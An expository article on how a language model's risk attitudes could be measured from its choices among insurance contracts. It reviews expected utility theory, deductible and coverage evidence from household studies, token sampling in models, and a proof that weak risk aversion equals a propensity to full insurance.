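# Measuring a language model's risk attitudes from its choices among insurance contracts

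## Risk, insurance and choice: the background

Do a language model's choices among insurance contracts show how it treats risk? A language model is a program, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that responds to text with more text. Risk aversion is, roughly, a preference for the safer of two options that pay the same on average. Insurance is the usual example, since the buyer pays a small, certain premium to avoid a large, uncertain loss.

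Economists have used insurance to illustrate risk aversion since Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt gave the concept its modern form in the 1960s. *Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2023) compares contracts that have the same price and pay the same amounts with the same probabilities, but in different circumstances. One contract pays when the buyer has suffered the loss, while another may pay when she has not. Under a few assumptions about the agent (whoever or whatever makes the choice), consistently preferring the contract that pays when the loss happens is equivalent to risk aversion. Nobody seems to have published a test of this preference in a language model. Researchers have measured models' risk attitudes with gambles, investment portfolios and short fictional scenarios, but it is unclear how far those results apply to insurance.

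People have begun to use AI agents, models that can carry out tasks on websites and in other software, to shop for insurance. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026), the American marketplaces The Zebra and Insurify have opened to consumers' personal agents. Buddy lets an agent get a quote, activate the policy and pay for it, though so far only in early access. Visavadia reported in *MoneySuperMarket brings insurance price comparison to ChatGPT* (2026) that the comparison site MoneySuperMarket is bringing its service to OpenAI's personal agents.

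An agent choosing an insurance policy has to weigh a certain cost against an uncertain loss, and its user has rarely told it how. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that users can't specify their preferences in advance for every decision they delegate, so the model relies on its default risk attitude. They add that if models make many such choices in one market, this default starts to affect how the market allocates resources. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, treat the right attitude as the one that best serves the user's goals, so an agent can fail the user by being too cautious or too bold. Both arguments give users a reason to learn a model's risk attitude before delegating decisions to it.

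### Averages, utilities and sure amounts

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability. A coin toss that pays 20 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10. In a 1738 essay, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), Bernoulli presented this rule as one that mathematicians already agreed on. He described it as multiplying each gain by the number of ways it can occur, adding the products, and dividing by the total number of equally likely cases.

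An agent that cares only about the average is risk neutral, and finds the toss exactly as good as a sure 10. Plenty of people would rather have the sure 10, and some would settle for 8. Expected utility theory accounts for them by putting a number u(x), the utility of x, in place of each payoff x. The utility stands for how much the outcome is worth to the agent, and the theory averages utilities where the older rule averaged money:

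EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

where p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on. Risk aversion then comes from the shape of u. A utility function is concave when each further unit adds less than the one before. The square root is a simple case: the first 10 units add 3.16 to utility and the next 10 add only 1.31. For an agent with this function the toss has an expected utility of ½ × √20 + ½ × √0, or about 2.24, well below the 3.16 of a sure 10.

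This agent finds a sure 5 exactly as good as the toss, because √5 is also about 2.24. Economists call that sure amount the certainty equivalent. A certainty equivalent below the expected value indicates risk aversion, one equal to it risk neutrality, and one above it a taste for risk. Mikaelson and colleagues had language models choose between this same toss and sure amounts from 5 to 15, with payoffs in a play currency called Tokens. A model that prefers the toss to a sure 7 but prefers a sure 8 to the toss has a certainty equivalent between 7 and 8.

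There is still disagreement about what utility is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) contrasts the view that utility corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire, with the view that it is only a convenient way to represent preferences, which the entry associates with contemporary economists. A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s supports the second view. It shows that if an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy a short list of axioms, there is some utility function whose expectation those preferences maximise. This is a fairly undemanding claim to make about a language model, because it concerns the pattern of the model's choices and does not require the model to have desires.

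A more awkward problem is that concave utility may be the wrong explanation of why an agent avoids risk. Two people might both value money linearly, so that the second £50 is worth as much to them as the first, and yet one happily bets £100 on a coin toss while the other hates to. Critics discussed in Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* take this to show that a dislike of risk and a declining value of money are different attitudes, which expected utility theory treats as one. The economist Matthew Rabin also showed that if an expected-utility maximiser would turn down an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 however rich she was, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum. Hardly anyone would refuse the larger bet no matter how much they could win, so if people do refuse the small one, concave utility is probably not the reason.

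Mikaelson and colleagues concede that their measurements do not separate the two attitudes. They argue, however, that maximising the expected number of units is strong evidence that a model is risk neutral, provided nothing suggests that the units become more valuable as they accumulate. If a model prefers the sure thing, its certainty equivalent alone does not show which attitude is responsible. This is one attraction of defining risk aversion without a utility function, as the insurance definition does.

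### The terms of an insurance contract

The coin toss becomes an insurance problem if the agent already owns something worth 20 and has an even chance of losing it. Without insurance, she ends up with 20 or 0, as in the coin toss. Her existing risk is the uncertain loss she faces before she picks a contract.

The premium is the price of a contract, which she pays whether or not the loss happens. A premium is actuarially fair when it equals the average amount that the contract pays out. Full insurance, which repays the whole loss, pays 20 half the time here, so its fair premium is 10. Real insurers charge more than the fair premium because they have expenses to cover, and the excess is called the loading. Maccheroni and colleagues write, citing an actuarial textbook, that an insurer charging only the fair premium would probably not stay in business for long.

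Much of the insurance people buy is partial. Under proportional cover, the insurer repays a fixed fraction of any loss, called the coverage share. Under a deductible, the buyer bears the first part of the loss and the insurer repays the rest, often only up to a limit. Maccheroni and colleagues give health insurance as the typical example of proportional cover, and property insurance as that of a deductible with a limit. The contracts compare as follows at fair premiums for the agent who may lose 20.

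| Contract | Payment after the loss | Fair premium | She ends with, after the loss | She ends with, if no loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Coverage share of 60% | 12 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Deductible of 5 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Full insurance | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

She has 10 on average in every row, and more cover brings the two outcomes closer together. With only one possible size of loss, the deductible of 5 is equivalent to a coverage share of 75%. When losses vary, the two kinds of contract are no longer equivalent. For example, on a loss of 4, a 60% share pays 2.4 and a deductible of 5 pays nothing.

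The loading makes it hard to infer much from whether someone buys. Full insurance at a premium of π leaves the agent with 20 − π for certain, so she gains from it whenever 20 − π is more than her certainty equivalent for the uninsured risk. The square-root agent, whose certainty equivalent is 5, will pay up to 15. Another risk-averse agent, with a certainty equivalent of 9, will pay no more than 11. At a premium of 13 the first buys but the second refuses, as would a risk-neutral or risk-seeking agent. Maccheroni and colleagues therefore think one can call people who buy at high premiums risk averse, but can say little about those who decline. *Risk-insurance parity* (2025) likewise treats a purchase as the joint result of the buyer's preferences and the premium.

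An agent also needs to see a contract's terms before its choice can reflect them. In September 2026 the insurance marketplace Insurify blocked Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, complaining that it showed prices without limits or deductibles (Hemenway, *Online Insurance Marketplace Insurify Blocks Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse*, 2026). Insurify has a commercial interest in how agents use its quotes, but if its complaint is accurate, someone choosing from such a list can compare little besides price, and the choice would be poor evidence of an attitude to risk.

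### Inferring preferences from choices

Economists cannot observe preferences directly, so they usually infer them from choices, an approach Paul Samuelson pioneered in 1938. Someone who takes one option when another was available reveals a preference for the option taken. Economists and philosophers disagree about how much this establishes. The least controversial position, as Stefánsson describes it, is that a rational person who prefers B to A will tend to choose B. Some economists have gone further and defined the preference as that tendency. This definition is convenient for studying language models because it avoids any argument about what goes on inside them. But on a strict reading, if a model picks the worse policy because it misread the deductible, it preferred that policy.

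It also matters whether a choice has real consequences. A driver who buys a policy has to pay for it, while someone who ticks the same policy in a questionnaire pays nothing and has less reason to think hard about it. Theories of choice still depend on hypothetical cases, because they assume preferences over far more gambles than anyone will ever face. The economist Robert Aumann objected to this in 1962. In a passage that Stefánsson quotes, he suggested that a person asked about situations he will never face might feel unable to reach an honest decision.

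The economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences is harder to apply to a language model. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) adopts it by treating the principle a model gives in reply to a general question as a stated preference, and the decision it makes in a concrete, detailed scenario as a revealed one. By this definition, a model that describes itself as cautious with money has stated a preference, and if it then picks an insurance policy for a family described in the prompt, it has revealed one. But the family does not exist and nobody pays the premium, so an economist would class both replies as answers to hypothetical questions.

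Mikaelson and colleagues try to make the stakes more real by offering GPUs, the chips that models run on, as an outside incentive in some choices. They still warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent. When an agent buys a real insurance policy, its choice has consequences, but they fall on the user.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token in this sense is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and has nothing to do with the play currency above. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the software then draws the next token at random in accordance with them. In the notation of Buchanan and Foster, token i comes next with probability

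P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where uᵢ is the token's score, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that governs how evenly the probability spreads. (Economists will recognise the random utility model, which they use for people whose choices vary.)

Suppose a prompt asks a model to answer A to buy a policy or B to go without, and A's score is 1 higher than B's, while all other tokens score too low to matter. At a temperature of 1, the model answers A 73% of the time. This rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always gives the higher-scoring answer, however small the difference in scores. The same scores can therefore look like a strong or weak preference for insurance, depending on the temperature.

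In Buchanan and Foster's experiments, the model makes each choice with a single token. In one example prompt, it must choose between a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% and another with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%, answering only A or B. For models with public weights, they read the token scores directly. For proprietary models, whose scores are hidden, they repeat the question and estimate the underlying preference from the answers. They compare a one-token reply to quick, intuitive human judgement, which psychologists contrast with step-by-step reasoning.

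Many current models reason in writing before they answer. Each token of that reasoning is also drawn at random, and the final letter depends on all of them. A model might work out the expected values and decline the policy in one run, then focus on the worst case and buy it in the next. In each run, the reasoning may make one answer almost certain before the model gives its letter, so the scores for that letter would make the choice look firmer than it is. To see the variation, the tester has to repeat the whole process, including the reasoning. Testers can't always turn the reasoning off. Mikaelson and colleagues compared reasoned with direct answers in a series of OpenAI models, but dropped the comparison for the newest models they tested because several of them don't offer that option.

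Each answer is a single random draw from the answers the model might give. If a model buys the policy in 70% of runs, a tester who asks once has a 30% chance of recording a refusal, which may look just like a refusal from a model that always refuses. For this reason, Mikaelson and colleagues presented each of their eleven sure amounts 50 times, at a temperature of 1. With 50 independent answers, the standard error on that 70% would be about 6.5 percentage points, so an observed rate of 60% or 80% would not be very surprising. Halving the error takes 200 answers.

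## What buying insurance at market prices reveals

Repeating a question shows how often a model buys a policy but doesn't explain why it buys. Economists have the same difficulty explaining why people buy insurance, even though they have far more data on people.

Suppose a buyer faces a loss L with probability p, and full insurance costs (1 + λ)pL, where λ is the loading as a fraction of the fair premium. Buying it replaces an uncertain outcome with a certain one that is worse on average by λpL. If she knew the odds, understood the contract and was free to refuse it, the usual inference is that she dislikes this risk enough to pay λpL to be rid of it. She may not dislike risk in general, and might also buy lottery tickets.

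Refusing a policy shows only that a person would not pay its premium, which can be much higher than her expected loss. *Economics of Property Insurance* (Jung and Jung, 2025) examined 8.7 million American home insurance contracts and found that the expected loss was typically only 28% of the premium. A fairly risk-averse person who would pay up to double her expected loss for cover would still refuse such a policy.

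### Why a risk-averse buyer leaves part of the loss uninsured

Someone who would accept full insurance at the asking price may still prefer to buy a little less. In *Aspects of Rational Insurance Purchasing*, a reprint of a 1968 paper, Mossin (1992) asked how much cover a person facing a given risk should buy. As Schlesinger (2006) states the resulting theorem in *Mossin's Theorem for Upper‐Limit Insurance Policies*, the best choice is full insurance at a fair premium and less than full insurance when the premium carries a proportional loading. The theorem assumes a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser with a smooth utility function.

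A fully insured buyer ends up equally rich whether or not the loss happens. If she gives up one dollar of cover, she saves (1 + λ)p in premium and loses p on average in payouts, so she gains λp on average. She now risks losing one dollar, but that risk is too small to matter to someone who bears no other. She therefore keeps cutting her cover until the risk she has taken back outweighs the saving.

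Take the square-root agent from the previous section, who has an even chance of losing all of her 20, and suppose the loading is 20%. Each unit of cover then costs 0.6. Full insurance costs 12 and leaves her with a sure 8, which she prefers to going uninsured, since that is worth only 5 to her. But if she can choose any amount of cover c, she maximises

½√(0.4c) + ½√(20 − 0.6c)

and the answer is c = 13.3, or two thirds of the loss. She ends up with 5.3 or 12, which is as good to her as a sure 8.33. So the same agent takes full insurance when the alternative is nothing and rejects it when she can buy less. *Full Coverage for Minor, Recurrent Losses?* puts the two halves together: that 2002 paper has a risk-averse agent willing to pay more than the fair price for full insurance, but choosing it only if there is no loading.

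The result does not depend much on the form of the contract. Hong (2019), in *Remarks on the Mossin Theorem*, proved it for any restricted class of contracts whose most generous contract covers the whole loss, provided the buyer's other wealth is certain. When other wealth is uncertain, Hong found that for policies with an upper limit and an unfair premium, partial insurance is always optimal, whatever the buyer's attitude to risk. In that setting, a tester can't infer from a choice of partial over full cover whether the buyer is risk averse.

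Many people buy full insurance at loaded prices anyway. *Optimal Insurance* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and colleagues, 2023) quotes Mossin's own remark that "some of our best friends take full coverage". It also cites Segal and Spivak, who showed that full insurance can be optimal at a loaded price for agents with first-order risk aversion. Such an agent's dislike of a small risk shrinks in proportion to the risk's size, whereas under smooth expected utility it shrinks with the square of the size. The last dollar of risk therefore still matters to her, so the argument against full insurance, which treats it as negligible, fails. Someone who pays a loaded price for full insurance may be no more cautious overall than the square-root agent, but she doesn't fit smooth expected utility.

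### What one deductible implies

Many estimates of people's risk aversion come from their choice of deductible. Suppose an insurer offers a policy with a $1,000 deductible, or the same policy with a $500 deductible for $100 more. The chance of a claim is 4%, and any claim would exceed $1,000. The lower deductible saves the buyer $500 in 4% of cases, so she pays an extra $100 for an expected saving of $20.

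With the lower deductible she is $100 worse off if nothing happens and $400 better off if she has to claim. An expected-utility maximiser accepts this only if

0.04 × [u(w − 600) − u(w − 1,000)] ≥ 0.96 × [u(w) − u(w − 100)]

where w is her wealth after paying for the cheaper policy. The bracket on the left spans 400 dollars and the one on the right spans 100. Since 0.04 × 400 is 16 and 0.96 × 100 is 96, the average dollar on the left has to be worth at least six times the average dollar on the right. In other words, becoming less than $1,000 poorer has to make money six times as valuable to her. That is hard to believe of someone who owns a house.

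Economists often summarise curvature with the exponential utility function u(x) = −exp(−rx), where absolute risk aversion, r, is the same at every level of wealth. This buyer needs an r of at least 0.00234 per dollar. Multiplying r by wealth gives relative risk aversion, which is about 470 for someone with $200,000. The square-root function has a relative risk aversion of ½, and with the same wealth it would justify paying about $20.04 for the lower deductible. A buyer with an r of at least 0.00234 must also refuse an even chance of losing $300 or winning any sum, however large, because under this function the utility gained from even an unlimited prize is smaller than the utility lost with $300.

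Real households make choices much like this one. *(Over)insuring Modest Risks* (Sydnor, 2010) found that most home insurance customers bought low deductibles for well above their expected value. Gershkov and colleagues report that about 48% of the more than 50,000 households in Sydnor's sample chose a $500 deductible. These households paid $715 on average, when a $1,000 deductible would have cost them $615. Their claim rate was 4.3%, so they paid the extra $100 for at most $21.50 of expected value. Another 35% chose a $250 deductible, paying $87 more than the price of the $500 one for about $12.50 of expected value. When Sydnor fitted a standard model of risk aversion to the choices, the estimated risk aversion was implausibly large.

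Rabin's calibration theorem, published in 2000, shows that any concave utility function has the same problem, not just the exponential. Suppose an agent refuses the bet from the previous section, an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100, at every level of wealth. Then the next $105 must add less utility than the last $100. Because the utility function is concave, a dollar at the top of that range is worth at most 100/105 as much as a dollar at the bottom, $205 lower. The same reduction applies over each further $205, so a dollar is worth less than a tenth as much to the agent after a gain of $10,000.

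The shrinking steps add up to at most 205 × 21 = 4,305 dollars, valued at what a dollar is worth to her now, so no prize can be worth more to her than that. Each dollar gains at least 5% in value for every $205 she loses, so losing $3,075 is at least as bad as giving up about 4,420 dollars valued the same way. She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $3,075, whatever the prize. Rabin's tighter calculation lowers the loss to the $2,000 mentioned earlier.

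The argument assumes that the agent would refuse the small bet over a wide range of wealth and that u applies to her total wealth. Cox and Sadiraj objected to the second assumption. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, summarises their reply as saying that the problem arises for expected utility of wealth but not for expected utility of income. Someone who values each gain or loss separately can be cautious about $100 without being absurdly cautious about $2,000. Giving up expected utility does not necessarily avoid the problem, since Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that similar arguments apply to a broad range of rival theories.

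### Curvature or distorted probabilities

A buyer who values every dollar equally would also pay $100 for $20 of expected value if she acted as though the chance of a claim were 20%, because 0.2 × $500 is $100. That choice alone doesn't distinguish her from the buyer with the sharply curved utility function, but a second one can. To cut the deductible from $500 to $250, the buyer who overweights the probability would pay up to $50, while the buyer with the curved function would pay only about $23, because the smaller loss doesn't reduce her wealth to the range where she values each dollar so highly.

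In *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (2013), Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues applied this idea to 4,170 households that had bought both car and home insurance from one American company. Each household had chosen a deductible for car collisions, one for other damage to the car (comprehensive cover), and one for the home. The economists knew the prices each household was offered, and estimated its chance of a claim from its characteristics and claims record. The paper's 2011 draft gives average prices and claim probabilities, which we can use to work out roughly what each cut in the deductible was worth.

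| Cover | Mean chance of a claim | Price of cutting the deductible from $1,000 to $500 | Expected value of that cut | Price of cutting it from $500 to $250 | Expected value of that cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, collision | 6.9% | $41 | $34.50 | $54 | $17.25 |
| Car, comprehensive | 2.1% | $23 | $10.50 | $30 | $5.25 |
| Home | 8.4% | $74 | $42.00 | $56 | $21.00 |

The most popular deductible was $500 for all three. At these averages, a home customer who chose it paid $74 for coverage with an expected value of $42 but would not pay $56 for coverage with an expected value of $21, so her choice sets a lower and an upper bound on her risk aversion.

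The estimates pointed mainly to distorted probabilities. Households behaved as if a 2% chance of a claim were 8%, a 5% chance 11%, and a 10% chance 16%. In the draft, Barseghyan and colleagues found relatively little curvature in utility once they allowed for this distortion. The version of loss aversion they tested, in which people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, could not produce the pattern on its own. Gershkov and colleagues report a later analysis of 3,629 of these households, in which 80% made choices consistent with a theory where probabilities are distorted and utility has no curvature.

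This is good evidence against curvature as the main explanation, but it doesn't show what the distortion is. A household might know that its chance of a claim is 2% and still weight it as if it were 8%, or it might believe that the chance is 8%. Barseghyan and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish the two. The households never saw the claim probabilities the economists had estimated for them.

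### One household, several attitudes

If insurance purchases reveal a household's general attitude to risk, that attitude should be the same in each kind of insurance it buys. Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum tested this with deductible choices in car and home insurance, assuming that households maximise expected utility and know their claim rates. They rejected the hypothesis that each household has a single stable attitude to risk, and many households appeared more risk averse about their homes than about their cars. Either households' attitudes differ between the two or the assumptions are wrong, and the evidence on probabilities gives reason to doubt the assumptions.

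Flood insurance buyers choose both a deductible and a limit on what the policy will pay, so their choices can be compared across small and large stakes. Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019) report in *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes* that no single underlying model could account for the choices that Collier and several colleagues studied in 2018. An estimate of risk aversion based on a household's deductible may therefore not fit the coverage limit it chose in the same policy.

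Part of the explanation may be the seller's influence. In the US National Flood Insurance Program, all insurers sell the same policy at the same rates. Collier and Ragin (2018), in *The Influence of Sellers on Contract Choice*, found that in a sample of 180,000 households, about 12% of new policyholders bought a coverage limit above the cost of replacing their home. The share ranged from zero at some insurers to a third at others, and differences remained after controlling for customers' characteristics.

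The opposite mistake is more common in ordinary home insurance. Cookson, Gallagher and Mulder (2024) studied contracts from 24 insurers in Colorado in *Coverage Neglect in Homeowners Insurance* and found that most homeowners had too little cover to rebuild after a total loss. Again, the shortfall differed widely between insurers, even for similar customers. This evidence isn't enough to conclude that the flood customers were cautious or that the Colorado homeowners were bold.

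The largest recent set of estimates, from Jung and Jung, has a different weakness. They calculate each household's risk aversion by assuming that it is indifferent between its policy and no insurance. This treats everything the household pays above its expected claims, 73% of the premium on average, as the most it would pay to avoid risk. Some of that money presumably covers the insurer's expenses. The contracts also come from mortgage servicers, which have to arrange insurance if a borrower's policy lapses, so many of these households had little freedom to go uninsured. Their mean risk aversion estimate of 79, on a scale where the house's rebuilding value is 1, is best read as a description of insurance prices.

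### Predicting purchases from measured attitudes

A laboratory experiment can remove the sellers and lenders, set the price at random and tell people the odds. Jaspersen and colleagues did this with 1,730 students and online workers. Participants earned money in a task and then risked losing part of it. In twelve scenarios with different prices and loss probabilities, they chose what share of the loss to insure. They also chose among lotteries with similar stakes, which the researchers used to measure their utility curvature, probability weighting, loss aversion and preference for certainty.

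Participants who measured one standard deviation higher in curvature, probability weighting or loss aversion bought around 4% more cover, while a taste for certainty made no detectable difference. But when the researchers used the lottery choices to predict how much cover each participant bought, all seventeen models of decision-making they tried, including expected utility and its main rivals, did worse than random guessing. Where the model that best ranked participants within a scenario predicted 10 percentage points more cover, people bought only 0.8 points more.

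The models were wrong in two main ways. They greatly overestimated how sensitive people were to price (by a factor of more than six, in the case of a simple expected-utility model). They also predicted at least as much cover for unlikely losses as for likely ones, whereas participants insured more when a loss was more likely. To test whether the errors came from moving from lotteries to insurance, Jaspersen and colleagues estimated a model from some of each person's insurance choices and used it to predict the rest. This model did better than the lottery-based ones, but still worse than assuming that each person would always buy their own average amount.

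The stakes were modest, and people may think harder about insuring a house. But the experimenters had stated the odds, so not knowing them cannot explain these failures. If language models behave like the participants, a certainty equivalent measured with coin tosses will poorly predict the insurance they buy.

### When the prompt states the odds

A purchase therefore depends on the buyer's attitude to risk, the price, her beliefs about the odds, how much she minds losses as such, and whether she understood the contract. Telling a language model the exact probability of a loss addresses only its beliefs about the odds, and not completely. A model given a figure of 4% has less room for a mistaken belief than a household guessing at its claim rate, but it may still weight 4% as if it were 15%. Its choice may also reflect what its training data contained about floods or car accidents instead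 of the stated figure.

The tester can offer the same model a cut in its deductible from $1,000 to $500, and another from $500 to $250, at a dozen different claim probabilities, and so learn whether utility curvature or probability distortion fits its choices better. This is an advantage over Barseghyan and colleagues, who had to work with whatever menus the company had offered its human customers.

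Even when the prompt states the exact odds, price is still a confound. A model that refuses insurance, like a person who does, may be risk-averse but find the premium too high. The tester could set a fair premium, but a risk-neutral model would then be indifferent and might choose either way. Asking the model to choose between matched contracts avoids the confound because both cost the same.

Loss aversion is harder to remove, since insurance is almost by definition about losses, and the word "insurance" may affect the model's choices. Misunderstanding is easier to check for in a model than in a customer. The tester can ask what the policyholder would end up with after a loss of $300, or $3,000, and exclude the choices of a model that answers incorrectly. However, a correct answer does not guarantee that the model used it when choosing.

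The prompt has to state the policyholder's wealth, because a model has none of its own. A household has some wealth, even if economists have to estimate it. If the prompt mentions only a possible loss of $1,000, the tester would have to make up a wealth figure for the utility function, and the estimate of the model's relative risk aversion would depend on that figure. An agent shopping for a real user also needs to know what the user owns. It also faces sellers, who strongly influenced human buyers even when the products and prices were identical.

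## Full insurance and the preference for certainty

An agent offered matched contracts cannot refuse insurance. In the paper by Maccheroni and colleagues, she must take one of two contracts with the same price and the same probability of each payment, so she can choose only when the money arrives.

The main example involves two farmers. One grows wine grapes, which heavy rain ruins, and the other grows rice, which drought ruins. The two kinds of weather are equally likely. Each farmer earns 0 when the weather ruins her crop and 1 otherwise. A rain contract pays 1 after heavy rain, and a drought contract pays 1 after a drought. The table leaves out the price, which is the same for both contracts.

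| Farmer and contract | Excess rain | Drought | Other weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape grower, rain contract | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grape grower, drought contract | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Rice farmer, rain contract | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Rice farmer, drought contract | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rain contract fully insures the grape grower. The drought contract would leave her with nothing in a wet year and twice her usual income in a dry one. The reverse is true for the rice farmer, so two equally risk-averse farmers buy different contracts. A tester could offer a language model the same two contracts twice and change only the crop. If the model took the rain contract both times, it would probably be responding to something other than risk, such as the word "rain".

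*Risk Aversion, Insurance Propensity, and Risk Measures* (Wang, 2023), a talk by one of the four economists, gives the example of a merchant whose ship is as likely to sink as to arrive. One contract pays her if the ship sinks, and another pays her the same amount if it arrives. For her, the first is insurance and the second is a gamble on the voyage, although they would be equally good bets for someone with no cargo on board.

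Firms face a milder version of this choice when they hedge. A firm can buy a contract that follows its losses exactly, or one that follows an index only loosely related to them. The chance that the payments will not match the losses is called basis risk. *Risk-insurance parity* uses such a firm as its example. It interprets a consistent preference for the first contract, when both cost the same and pay with the same probabilities, as aversion to basis risk.

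Matching the payments also ensures that neither contract pays more than the other in every circumstance. If one did, anyone who likes money would take it, and the tester would learn nothing about attitudes to risk. But matching limits which contracts a tester can use. Suppose a house has a 4% chance of burning down, and the only possibilities are fire and no fire. A contract that pays after a fire has no match, because no other event has a 4% probability. The tester has to add such an event, just as the farmers' example needs both rain and drought.

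### An example with three possible losses

Suppose an agent has 31 and is equally likely to lose 21, 6 or nothing. Full insurance costs 9 and leaves her with 22 whatever happens. A matched contract also costs 9, but pays 6 if she loses 21, nothing if she loses 6, and 21 if she loses nothing.

| | Loss of 21 | Loss of 6 | No loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth before premium and payment | 10 | 25 | 31 |
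| Full insurance pays | 21 | 6 | 0 |
| She ends with | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| The matched contract pays | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| She ends with | 7 | 16 | 43 |

The average of 7, 16 and 43 is also 22, because the two contracts cost the same and pay the same on average. The premium of 9 is fair, but the comparison works just as well at a loaded price. If both contracts cost 15, she would choose between a sure 16 and an equal chance of 1, 10 or 37, which also average 16.

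The square-root agent from earlier sections values the matched contract, at a price of 9, the same as a sure 19.4. Full insurance leaves her with a sure 22, so she takes it. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between the two. There are four other ways to distribute payments of 21, 6 and 0 over the three states, and all of them leave 22 on average. The mildest pays 21 after the large loss, nothing after the small one and 6 if there is no loss, so she ends with 22, 16 or 28. This is worth 21.7 to her, so she gives up little by taking it instead of full insurance. The harshest pays nothing after the large loss, 6 after the small one and 21 if there is no loss. It leaves her with 1, 22 or 43, which is worth only 16.7 to her. A tester who used only the mildest contract could easily miss a modest dislike of risk.

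### The two definitions

The existing risk, w, is the change in the agent's wealth in each state of the world, which is −21, −6 or 0 in the example. The variable f is what a contract pays in each state, less its premium, so an agent who holds the contract faces w + f on top of her initial wealth. The symbol ≿ means that she prefers the option on the left or is indifferent, and E[f] is the average of f.

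Weak risk aversion requires

E[f] ≿ f for every random payoff f.

This is the definition that goes back to Arrow and Pratt, and it covers any agent who never prefers a gamble to its average. Full insurance at a premium of π pays −w, the whole loss, and so comes to −w − π after the premium. Propensity to full insurance requires

w + (−w − π) ≿ w + (h − π)

for every existing risk w, every premium π, and every h that pays the same amounts as −w with the same probabilities. On the left the risk cancels out, which leaves −π for certain. On the right it generally doesn't cancel, because h may pay in the wrong states.

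Maccheroni and colleagues (*American Economic Review*, 2025, Theorem 1) prove that the two requirements are equivalent for any agent whose preferences are transitive and law invariant. Transitivity means that an agent who weakly prefers A to B and B to C also weakly prefers A to C. Law invariance means that the agent is indifferent between two prospects with the same payoffs and the same probabilities, whatever events trigger them.

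An agent with law-invariant preferences can still care when a contract pays, because law invariance applies to everything the agent ends up with, and the contract is only part of that. A grape grower with no crop this year would have to be indifferent between the rain contract and the drought contract. If she has a crop at stake, the two contracts leave her with different distributions of income, and she may strongly prefer one of them.

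### Why they are equivalent

Weak risk aversion implies propensity to full insurance. Full insurance leaves the agent with −π for certain. The matched contract leaves w + h − π, which also averages −π because h has the same average as −w. A weakly risk-averse agent never prefers a gamble to getting its average for certain, so it never prefers the matched contract to full insurance.

The converse is harder to prove because a preference for full insurance over every matched contract covers only insurance choices, while weak risk aversion concerns every gamble. The proof has to start from an arbitrary gamble and find an insurance problem in which taking the matched contract produces that gamble.

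To do this, Maccheroni and colleagues prove the lemma that a random payoff has an average of zero exactly when it has the same distribution as a difference h − h′, where h and h′ have the same distribution as each other. It is simple to show that such a difference has an average of zero, because the averages of h and h′ cancel. The converse can be proved using running totals of the payoff when the states are equally likely.

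A gamble that pays 16, 7 or 43 with equal probability has an average payoff of 22. Subtracting 22 from each outcome gives −6, −15 and 21, which add up to 0.

| Outcome of the gamble | 16 | 7 | 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average | −6 | −15 | +21 |
| Running total including this state (h) | −6 | −21 | 0 |
| Running total before this state (h′) | 0 | −6 | −21 |

In each column, h minus h′ equals the distance from the average. The distances sum to zero, so h ends at zero, which is where h′ begins. The last two rows therefore contain the same three numbers, shifted by one place. Because the states are equally likely, h and h′ have the same distribution.

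Now let h be the existing risk, so that the agent loses 6, 21 or 0, and full insurance pays her back whatever she loses. Reversing the sign of h′ gives a contract that pays 0, 6 or 21, which is matched to full insurance. This is the earlier example with its columns in a different order. If she starts with 31 and either contract costs 9, full insurance leaves her with 22 for certain, and the matched contract leaves her with 16, 7 or 43, the gamble we started from. An agent with a propensity to full insurance must therefore weakly prefer 22 to this gamble.

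The same steps work for any number of equally likely states. If the distances from the average are d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, then in state s the running totals are

h(s) = d₁ + … + dₛ and h′(s) = d₁ + … + dₛ₋₁

with h′ equal to zero in the first state. Every gamble of this kind is what an agent would be left with if she turned down full insurance for some matched contract. If she never prefers to turn it down, she never prefers a gamble to its average, which is weak risk aversion.

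Many gambles with unequal probabilities reduce to this case. For example, a 40% chance of winning is the same as winning in two of five equally likely states. Continuous outcomes, such as the amount of damage from a storm, need a different argument, because the running totals can grow without limit as the number of states increases. For bounded payoffs, Maccheroni and colleagues reorder the states so that the totals stay between the lowest and highest deviations from the average, and then take a limit. Unbounded payoffs take them considerably more work.

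Whitmeyer (2026), in *By Law, Every Zero-Mean Risk Is the Difference of Two Equally Distributed Risks*, found a much shorter proof for this case. Whitmeyer splits the gamble into fair bets that each have one possible gain, x, and one possible loss, y. For each bet, we can join the ends of the interval from −y to x to make a circle, pick a point on it at random, and move that point a distance x around the circle. The new point has the same distribution as the old one. The new value minus the old is x if the move doesn't cross the join and −y if it does. These two outcomes have the probabilities that make the bet fair.

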